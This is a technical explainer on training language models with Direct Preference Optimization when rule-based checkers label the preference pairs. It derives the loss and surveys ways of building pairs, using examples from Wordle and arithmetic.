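# Direct Preference Optimization on Rule-Based Environments with Verifiable Outcomes

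## Preference pairs, checkable outcomes and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where one response is better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented it as a simpler way to fit a model to human judgements. The method's arithmetic is the same whether a person or a program picks the better response. The program can be an arithmetic checker, a board game referee, a proof checker, a sandbox where the model calls software tools, or a physics simulator. Such programs cost little to run and give the same result for the same response every time, which makes them attractive for teaching models to reason.

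### From imitation to reward

A language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, where the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probability distribution is the policy. The product of the token probabilities is $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$. This product is tiny for any response of normal length, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

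After pretraining on a large body of text, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model's weights to raise $\log \pi(y\mid x)$, the log-probability of each response $y$ given its prompt $x$. This trains the model to imitate good responses but gives it no examples of bad ones to avoid. It also requires someone to supply the good responses, and people often find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to write a good one.

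In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, usually from the SFT model. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response to a prompt a single score, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. The policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward high scores. For years that algorithm was usually proximal policy optimization (PPO).

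RLHF of this kind is cumbersome because PPO has to generate text throughout training and needs another network, the value model, to predict the policy's expected score. *Tulu 3* (2024), a detailed account of how one team trained an open family of models, reports that a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one. Average scores were similar, with DPO slightly ahead, though the team had not tuned PPO much.

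### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that RLHF already has:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ generates, $r(x,y)$ is its reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training starts. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

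The drift is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats from the reference model.

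The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model for two reasons. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference model may get high scores for poor responses. Second, the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. If an exact checker replaces the reward model, the first reason becomes much weaker, but the second remains.

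**The best policy.** The KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, so reward and fine fit inside one average, that of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that and defines a new policy:

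$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The optimal policy is the reference model with the probability of each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, then setting $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimal policy is right 99.6% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the odds increase by a factor of only 2.7, and the optimal policy is right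 2.7% of the time. In both cases, the correct responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and any response that has zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the optimal policy.

**The reward as a ratio.** Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turn it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

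$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term still contains $Z(x)$, which is hard to compute.

**From rewards to choices.** It drops out once the data consist of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, links rewards to choices. It puts the probability that a judge prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ at

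$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. RLHF commonly trains its reward models on this formula. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels.

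**The loss.** The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

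A preference pair $(x,y^+,y^-)$ consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. *Tulu 3* computed the reference log-probabilities once, before training, so the reference model did not have to stay in memory.

The derivation describes the optimum exactly if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it gives less information about the training that leads to it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that no theorem establishes how much a given fall in the DPO loss raises the expected reward. A lower loss means that the policy separates the recorded pairs better, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also answers more questions correctly.

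### One pair in numbers

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default. Suppose the two models assign these log-probabilities, in nats, to the two responses in a pair:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Policy, partway through training | −38 | −41 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

When training begins, the policy and the reference model are the same, so for every pair the log-ratios and the margin are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.693$. In the table, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 nats and that of the rejected response has fallen by 3. The margin is therefore $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.474$.

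These changes are large for a whole response but small for each token. A gain of 2 nats makes a response about 7.4 times as likely, but spread evenly over 40 tokens it is 0.05 nats per token, which raises each token's probability by roughly 5%. The loss also depends on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.5 for a summarisation task, and with that value the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079.

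The gradient, meaning the direction in which training changes the weights, shows how the loss treats such a pair. With $m$ for the margin, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,(g^+-g^-)\big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weakens this push as the margin $m$ grows. The factor was 0.5 at the start and is 0.38 for the pair in the table. It would approach 1 for a pair that the policy ranked in the wrong order by a large margin. Rafailov and colleagues tried the update without this factor and found that the model could degenerate.

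The loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected response's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.474, even though the chosen response had become less likely (researchers call this likelihood displacement).

### When a program does the marking

In one of the first DPO experiments, a sentiment classifier, rather than people, labeled the preference pairs. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. For each of 25,000 openings, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations and used the classifier to pick the more positive one in each of the six possible pairs. The classifier was itself a trained network, so its labels were a model's predictions. A rule-based check works differently, as a simple arithmetic problem shows.

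*A pack holds 6 pencils. How many pencils are there in 17 packs and 8 loose pencils?* One response reads "17 × 6 = 102, and 8 more makes 110." Another is longer and friendlier and explains multiplication, but it miscalculates 17 × 6 as 112 and gives the answer as 120.

Most people who check the sum will vote for the first response, but someone in a hurry may skip the check and prefer the second for its manner. Human votes vary widely on harder material. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people compare the same summaries, two people agreed 65% of the time in one comparison and 87% in another. The Bradley-Terry model suits such data because it treats each vote as a random outcome with some probability.

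A learned judge, such as a reward model, might score the two responses 1.3 and 0.9, or the reverse. It is more consistent than people, but it also repeats its errors consistently. If it has learned to score longer responses higher, it will favour them throughout training, and the policy will grow wordier. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses lengthen in this way when an off-the-shelf reward model scored open-ended answers. Xiao and Zhu call the general problem overoptimization. A reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want, so training hard against it can make the results worse.

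A rule extracts the last number from each response and compares it with 110. The first response passes and the second fails, and repeating the check gives the same results. This is an example of a checker, a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether a response, a move or a whole episode succeeds. A verifiable outcome is a result that a checker can decide without human or model judgement. *Tulu 3* uses the term in a similar way, and replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Its checkers covered school word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with a testable constraint, such as a word limit, with nearly 30,000 prompts in total. Adding a reward model's score to the checker's result introduced noise and worked less well than using the checker alone.

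A rule-based environment extends the idea from the pencil sum, which needs one response and one comparison, to tasks with many steps. It is a program that holds a state, applies fixed rules to the model's actions and scores the result. In a board game, the state is the position and the actions are moves. In a tool sandbox, the state might be a set of files or a customer database. The full sequence of states and actions in one episode is called a trajectory, and it can replace the response $y$ in everything above.

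Rule-based checkers can also make mistakes. A checker that compares strings would reject "one hundred and ten" when it expects 110, and 0.5 or 1/2 when it expects 2/4, which is why Lanchantin and colleagues used a toolkit that recognises equivalent forms. The *Tulu 3* team found that extracting answers more flexibly could raise reported scores on competition mathematics by up to 10 points without any change to the model. Lanchantin and colleagues also dropped multiple-choice problems, which are easy to check but make poor training material because a model can pick an option without any useful reasoning.

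A deeper limit is that the rule can check only what it can compute. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a puzzle about the number of apps on a phone. Two responses reach the correct answer, 35, one through sound reasoning and the other by making mistakes and correcting them by luck. An answer checker gives both full marks, so "correct" in a preference pair means correct by the rule, which may cover only the last line.

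### Stored or fresh responses

In the original recipe, the SFT model generates all the responses, someone labels them, and training then runs on this fixed set. The drawback of this offline training is that, as the policy changes, it keeps learning from the mistakes of a model it no longer resembles. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, describes the same problem in a related method, in which the model imitates its own correct answers. Stored samples and fresh samples from the current model worked about equally well early in training, but the fresh ones worked better later.

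Lanchantin and colleagues distinguish online, semi-online and offline training by one number, $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. In online training $s=1$, so every update uses responses from the current policy. In offline training $s$ is infinite. Semi-online training covers the values in between, and their experiments include refreshes every 5, 10 and 100 updates. It also lets the generating model process many prompts in parallel without waiting for each update. Whether to keep the reference model frozen or refresh it along with the generator is a separate choice.

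Online training with human judges would require people to compare new outputs after every update. A checker can judge the outputs automatically. It can also supply the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is a serious alternative to DPO wherever outcomes are verifiable.

That competitor is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced as a variant of PPO without the value model. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ responses, 64 in that paper. Each response receives a reward $r_i$ and an advantage $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{std}$, computed from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, with a limit on how far one batch can move the policy and a KL penalty toward a reference model. If 2 of 8 responses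 pass a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this happens to a share $p^G+(1-p)^G$ of groups when the policy succeeds with probability $p$, which is 43% for $p=0.9$ and groups of eight. DPO can't learn from these groups either, since a pair needs one success and one failure. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards and no limit on the step, both methods update the policy along the same differences between a successful trajectory and a failed one, and differ only in how heavily they weight each pair.

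### What the evidence has to settle

The derivation does not rule out two problems. The policy may learn to separate the stored pairs without getting better at the task. It may also get better at the task but behave differently on other tasks, because the loss contains only the prompts and responses in the training set. Even the KL penalty in the original objective is averaged over those prompts, so it does not directly measure changes in other behavior, such as how the model translates a letter or whether it still declines dangerous requests.

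Researchers therefore test trained models on new instances of the same tasks (in-domain), on kinds of task absent from training (out-of-domain), and on the abilities and behaviour the models had before training (retention). For DPO with a checker, the results must show whether the trained ability improves and whether anything else gets worse.

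## How a rule-based environment produces preference pairs

A checker passes or fails one response at a time, but DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, with one marked better. Most ways of turning checker results into pairs follow the same steps:

1. For each prompt or starting state, generate $G$ responses or episodes, usually with the policy that will learn from them.
2. Run the checker on each one and record the score.
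3. Discard the prompt if every score is the same.
4. Pair a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Some developers make one pair per prompt, and others use every combination.
5. Filter the pairs, for example by length.
6. Minimise the DPO loss on the pairs that remain. In semi-online and online training, go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

Step 3 can cost a lot of data. *BEACON* (2025), which presents a method for deciding how many responses to sample, applies the same rule with a learned reward model: if all 16 responses to a prompt get identical scores, the prompt drops out of that round. Identical scores are rare when a reward model gives each response a decimal number. They are common when a checker only passes or fails, especially on very easy and very hard prompts. As with GRPO's groups, the chance that all $G$ samples have the same result is $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where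 $p$ is the policy's success rate. The average number of success-failure combinations is $G(G-1)\,p(1-p)$. For eight samples:

| Success rate of the policy | Chance of no pair | Average number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 2.7 |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 14.0 |

A developer who trains on every combination therefore gives a prompt of medium difficulty about five times the weight of a very hard or very easy one. Drawing more samples makes a pair more likely, but hard prompts can need many. At a success rate of 5%, the policy has to produce 59 responses for a 95% chance of at least one success. It makes sense to draw more samples for some prompts than for others. *BEACON* starts with three per prompt and adaptively draws more, up to 16. If the policy never solves a problem, the good response has to come from another source.

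### One Wordle position

In games and other tasks with many steps, developers also have to choose how much of an episode to include in each pair. In the word game Wordle, for example, a player has six attempts to guess a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, the game shows which letters are absent, which are in the word but in another place, and which are in the right place.

Suppose the first guess is CRANE. The feedback is that c, r and n are absent, a is in the word but not in third place, and e is correct in fifth place. LATHE fits this feedback. Guessing CRANE again would repeat a failed guess, and SHADE can't be the answer because it puts the a back in third place. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) uses the same position to illustrate the mistakes of a small language model, which kept repeating guesses and ignoring feedback it had just received. Li was training the model for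 the LM Playschool Challenge, a competition in learning from dialogue games.

| Construction | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | A game that opens CRANE, LATHE and is won | A game that opens CRANE, SHADE and is lost |
| Two actions from one history | LATHE, from a won game | SHADE, from another game with the same opening |
| Branching | Whichever of LATHE and SHADE leads to the better continuation | The other one |
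| Corruption by rule | LATHE | CRANE, made by copying the previous guess over LATHE |
| Correction by a solver | LATHE, from the solver | SHADE, the policy's own guess |

### Whole answers and whole episodes

For tasks with a single response, the simplest pair consists of a correct response and an incorrect one. In the pencil problem, 110 passed and 120 failed. The checker tests only the final number, but DPO changes the probability of the whole text. Pairing responses this way therefore assumes that the text of a correct response is, on balance, better than the text of an incorrect one. That assumption fails when sound reasoning ends in a slip or when muddled reasoning reaches the right answer by luck, and the checker can also be wrong.

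*CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this problem for an agent that operates a phone. It samples several reasoning texts for each action, and a rule scores the action by distance from the target for a tap, word overlap for typed text, and exact match for anything else. Separately trained models then estimate how much each stage of the reasoning raises the log-probability of the right action. A chosen response must reach the right action, and every stage must have raised that log-probability. The rejected response misses the action and has the lowest total gain. The pairs therefore depend partly on learned models, although the rule still decides which responses can be chosen and which can be rejected.

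When the pairs are whole episodes, the same assumption must hold across many actions. In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) present a training environment with 15 dialogue games, each with a program called a game master that passes messages between players, enforces the rules and scores the result. For each successful game in their collection, they looked for one that began from the same state but ended in a loss or in an abort, usually because a player broke the format. This gave 10,123 trajectory-level pairs. Many different models had played these games, so the policy learned from other models' successes and mistakes as well as from play like its own.

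Log-probabilities add up token by token, so if two games both open with CRANE, the terms for that guess are identical and cancel out of the margin. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on DPO for structured output such as JSON, shows that the gradient contains only the tokens from the first difference onward. In these two games, the first difference is in the second guess. From the third guess on, the comparison is harder to interpret because the two players are responding to different feedback.

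Suppose the hidden word is BATHE. In one game the policy plays CRANE, SHADE, BATHE and wins. In another it plays CRANE, then repeats LATHE until it runs out of guesses. Training on these games as a trajectory-level pair raises the probability of SHADE after CRANE and lowers that of LATHE, even though LATHE was the better guess and the mistake was repeating it. With enough pairs, such errors partly average out because sensible guesses appear more often in games that end well, but Horst and colleagues obtained only 285 trajectory-level pairs from plain Wordle.

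### Two actions from the same position

A turn-level pair holds the history fixed and compares only the next action. For each turn in a successful game, Horst and colleagues looked for a different response to exactly the same history, which gave them 87,626 pairs, including 13,788 for plain Wordle. Much of the increase in pairs comes from assuming that every turn in a won game was good, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In the game that went CRANE, SHADE, BATHE, the guess SHADE counts as good because the player recovered from it. Still, a turn-level pair limits this kind of error to one decision. Li tried both turn-level pairs and pairs of entire remaining dialogues, and the latter left the model unable to keep to the required formats.

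Both responses in a pair must follow exactly the same history. In the derivation of DPO, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Li also built some pairs less strictly, by matching an action that led to an error with a successful response from a similar position in the same game. A good guess in the second position may contradict the feedback in the first.

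Branching replaces the assumption about won games with a measurement. In Li's version, the current policy plays 27 Wordle games and makes two different guesses at each of the first three rounds. Each branch continues to the end of its game, and a program then scores it on result, speed and strategy, with penalties for repeated or malformed guesses and for ignoring feedback. The two guesses at the fork form a pair, and the guess from the higher-scoring branch is the chosen response. If the scores are equal, there is no pair. Li obtained 77 pairs from 90 trajectories. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes similar methods for written reasoning, in which a tree search proposes several next steps and the pairs contrast the steps it selected with those it did not. Step-DPO also compares individual reasoning steps.

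The measurement is noisy, though. If the hidden word is BATHE, LATHE gets four letters right at once and its branch will probably do better. If the hidden word is ABIDE, SHADE puts the d in the right place. Among common words, that leaves only ABIDE and ABODE, whereas LATHE would also leave ADOBE, AMUSE, AWOKE and others. SHADE then becomes the chosen response if only results count. The position is the same in both cases, but the preference reverses because the outcome depends on a word hidden from the policy. Li's penalty for guesses that contradict the feedback counteracts this.

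Even without hidden information, a single continuation from each action is weak evidence of which action is better. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, one continuation from each gives the right order in 36% of cases, the wrong order in 16%, and a tie in the rest. After ties are dropped, 31% of the remaining pairs have the wrong label, even if the checker scores every episode correctly. With 64 continuations from each action, about 1% would have the wrong label.

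### Corrupted responses and solver corrections

A developer who knows which mistakes to expect can manufacture the rejected response. Li took clean, successful Wordle games, kept every guess that followed feedback, and damaged each one in up to four ways. In the position after CRANE, with LATHE as the good response, the rules work as follows:

- The first rule replaces LATHE with the previous guess, CRANE.
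- The second cuts it to its first four letters, LATH.
- The third changes letters until the result is missing from the game's word list.
- The fourth adds a second answer line, which breaks the required format.

No continuation is necessary, and the label of the rejected response is certain because the rule introduced the error. Li obtained 1,905 pairs from the first two rules and 1,906 from the others, using almost no resources.

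The construction relies on manufactured errors resembling real ones. None of Li's four rules produces a well-formed word that contradicts the feedback, such as SHADE, although this was one of the failures that prompted the work. Length errors match only in part, because the rule only makes words too short. In a real transcript, the same model reasoned correctly about where the letters went and then guessed RINGER, which has six letters. After training on the first two kinds of error, the model stopped repeating guesses in Li's small test but began to produce invalid words and double answers, which led to a second round. The original guess, used as the chosen response, may also be mediocre, since it only has to be better than the damaged copy.

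A solver instead starts with an error the policy actually made and supplies a better move. For Wordle, the solver can be a short program that deletes every word in the word list that conflicts with the feedback. If the policy guessed SHADE, the solver could replace it with LATHE. Li made 66 pairs this way and later added 345 corrections from a larger language model, GPT-5.5, which can explain a move but can also get it wrong.

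A solver can provide a good action where the policy never finds one. Games played by other models can do this too, but only for positions that occur in them, while a solver can provide an action for the exact position in which the policy went wrong. Solver pairs assume that the policy can learn to produce that action itself. This is doubtful when the policy reasons in writing before it moves, because the solver supplies only the action. In a word game, the chosen response might contain reasoning that supports SHADE but end with LATHE. Many environments also have no solver, and where one exists that needs little compute, there may be little need for a language model to do the task.

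### Pivotal token search

Branching works at the level of moves or steps, but Microsoft applied it to single tokens for Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls this method pivotal token search. It is based on the observation that whether a solution is correct often depends on only a few tokens.

In one example from the report, GPT-4o attempts a competition mathematics problem that it solves 31% of the time. It writes "negative", a token that had a probability of 0.31, and from there it will probably succeed. A later token with a probability of 0.12 puts the solution at risk again, although the final answer is still correct. If the whole text were used as a chosen response in DPO, training would strongly raise the probability of the risky token because it was so unlikely. Many other low-probability tokens that had no effect on the result would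 add noise.

The search goes as follows:

1. Take a question with a checkable answer and a full response to it. Keep only questions that the model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare elsewhere.
2. Estimate the success rate before and after a segment of the response, by sampling many completions from each point and checking their answers.
3. If the two rates are close, leave the segment alone. Otherwise split it and repeat the test on each part, until single tokens remain.
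4. For each token with a large jump, use the question and the text before the token as the prompt. Pair a next token that raises the success rate with one that lowers it.

The chosen and rejected responses are then single tokens, so nothing else in the solution can move the DPO margin.

Splitting finds a single pivotal token in a 500-token response with about a dozen estimates instead of 500. It can miss pivotal tokens when a segment contains a jump up and an equal jump down, because the estimates at the segment's two ends match. The tokens it does find are often not mistakes. In one algebra problem, cross-multiplying and multiplying both sides by each denominator were equally valid, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied. The preference pairs therefore favor whatever works for this model, which may not work for another.

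The Phi-4 team made about 250,000 pairs for this stage, more than half from multiple-choice questions and most of the others from mathematics and code. A second round of DPO followed, with full-length responses that GPT-4o had judged. The report gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | After SFT | Pivotal tokens only | Judged pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
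| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

On MATH, almost all of the gain came from the pivotal tokens. It is unclear whether working with single tokens caused it, because the table has no model trained on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same questions. The gain might instead be due to the questions and the answer checks.

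Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, return to the idea with more attention to noise. They look for tokens at which the success rate falls sharply. In one example a model factorises 1,092 and writes a second 7 where a 3 belongs, and most continuations from there are wrong. With 64 completions per token, the estimated rate moves around even when nothing has changed. If the true rate stayed at 50% through a response of 500 tokens, about six tokens would show an apparent drop of 0.2 by chance. Ko and colleagues therefore require a drop larger than

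$$0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

where $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ are the estimated success rates before and after the token. This threshold rises where the estimates are least certain. In the same imaginary response it would still let through one or two false alarms, so some of the detected tokens are probably noise.

As a test, they resampled failed solutions from just before and just after the first such token. For Llama-3.1-8B on school word problems, 60% of the new continuations were correct when they started before the token and 23% when they started after it. The tokens clearly matter, but finding them takes a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues tested every position instead of splitting, which took 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 responses, about 2.5 GPU-hours each.

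They also trained three small models on single-token pairs, with the harmful token as the rejected one. The gains were larger when the model had been unsure which token to choose, or had drawn an unlikely one by chance, than when it had given the harmful token a probability of around 99% or more. In the near-certain cases, training changed the token's average probability by at most 0.06 percentage points. Much of this difference is arithmetic, since a shift in log-odds that lowers one token's probability from 60% to 50% lowers another's from 99.5% only to 99.25%.

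### Which pairs to keep

Most advice on filtering comes from work with graded scores and starts with the gap between the two responses' scores. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference datasets, found that moderate gaps worked well and that the level of the scores also mattered. Training on high-scoring pairs, such as 9 and 7, gave an average result 9.35 points above training on low-scoring pairs, such as 3 and 1. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) took seven points along the distribution of reward scores for each prompt and ran DPO separately on each of the 21 ways of pairing them. A pass-or-fail checker gives only two scores, so there is only one kind of pair. Where the environment gives partial credit, as Li's Wordle score does, there is still a choice of which scores to pair. The advice about level may carry over as a preference for rejected responses that are near misses rather than nonsense,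 but that is a guess, because *AIR* measured chat and instruction-following with judged scores.

A second kind of gap comes from the model rather than the judge. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) computes the DPO margin $m$ of each pair and keeps the pairs where it is small, because the model barely separates the two answers and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient is still large. It treats negative margins as undesirable because they suggest that the preference label is reversed. This caution is sensible for human votes. But when an exact checker has labelled two complete answers, a negative margin more likely means that training has raised the probability of the wrong answer relative to the right one, and such pairs are among the most important to keep. The caution applies again to turn-level pairs with one continuation each, since nearly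 a third of the labels may be wrong.

The margin is a sum over tokens, so it can change just because the two responses differ in length. If a chosen response has 200 tokens and a rejected one has 400, lowering the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats lowers the chosen response's total by 2 nats and the rejected one's by 4. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin rises to 0.2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is right. This matters if wrong answers are usually longer, which is likely under a token limit because a response that reaches the limit before giving its answer fails the check. In whole games of Wordle, length also depends on the outcome, since a win ends the game early, a loss uses all six guesses, and an abort for a malformed guess may come after one. Choosing pairs of similar length removes most of this effect, though turn-level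 pairs such as LATHE and SHADE hardly need it.

Some developers want the two responses in a pair to differ in length. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) builds a short solution from the steps that successful solutions have in common, and trains the policy to prefer it to the model's other attempts. The paper argues that the short version keeps the steps that decide the answer and drops text that adds noise to the gradient. That may be right, but these pairs train the policy both to write less and to keep the decisive steps, and better accuracy could come from either.

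*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) gives the most general treatment of the problem, a theoretical one. It assumes that responses are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive, so a developer can generate a large pool of responses for each prompt but can pay for only $n$ comparisons. The paper treats the choice of which pairs to compare as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with which measurements to take.

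Their answer depends on two matrices. The first, $I$, describes how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to a change in each direction of its parameters. The second, $\Sigma_D$, describes how much the selected comparisons reveal about each direction. It is the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the selected pairs, where $g$ is the gradient of a pair's margin with respect to the parameters. In a simple linear model, $g$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the features of the two responses, so near-duplicates contribute almost nothing. Han and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by an amount proportional to

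$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\dagger$ denotes a form of matrix inverse and $\mathrm{tr}$ the sum of the diagonal entries. Upper and lower bounds both have this form, up to constants, so no cleverer use of the same labels could do fundamentally better.

To see how the rule behaves, suppose there are two features, with importance 4 and 1, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. If a share $w$ of the comparisons goes to the first feature, the trace is proportional to $4/w+1/(1-w)$. This equals 10 for an even split and 9 for the best split, which puts two thirds of the comparisons on the first feature. If every comparison goes to the more important feature, the policy never learns about the other one and the error does not shrink. How informative a pair is therefore depends on the rest of the set, so ranking pairs one by one can produce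 a poor selection.

The ideal design depends on the parameters of the optimal policy, which are unknown in advance, so Han and colleagues substitute those of the reference model and show that this makes the result worse by at most a constant factor. In simulations, the substitute did almost as well as the ideal and beat both random selection and the common practice of comparing the reference model's most likely responses. In tests on language models, it gave a better balance of reward and drift than arbitrary pairs when both used 175 comparisons of film-review continuations. When it selected half or slightly more of a dataset of 160,800 human preferences for training, the resulting model gave responses that GPT-4.1 chose more often.

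Much of this changes when a program provides the labels. Han and colleagues assume noisy votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a limited budget for buying them. A checker can label the whole pool using little compute compared with sampling and training. It also restricts which pairs are usable, because even an informative comparison between two correct answers ends in a tie and gives DPO nothing to learn. The criterion could still help to choose among the success-failure pairs when there are too many to train on, but none of their experiments used a rule-based checker. The advice to avoid near-duplicates also needs care here. LATHE and SHADE share three of their five letters, and the pairs from pivotal token search differ in a single token, but these pairs are useful because the small difference changes the result.

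## Theory: what the DPO loss does with error-free labels

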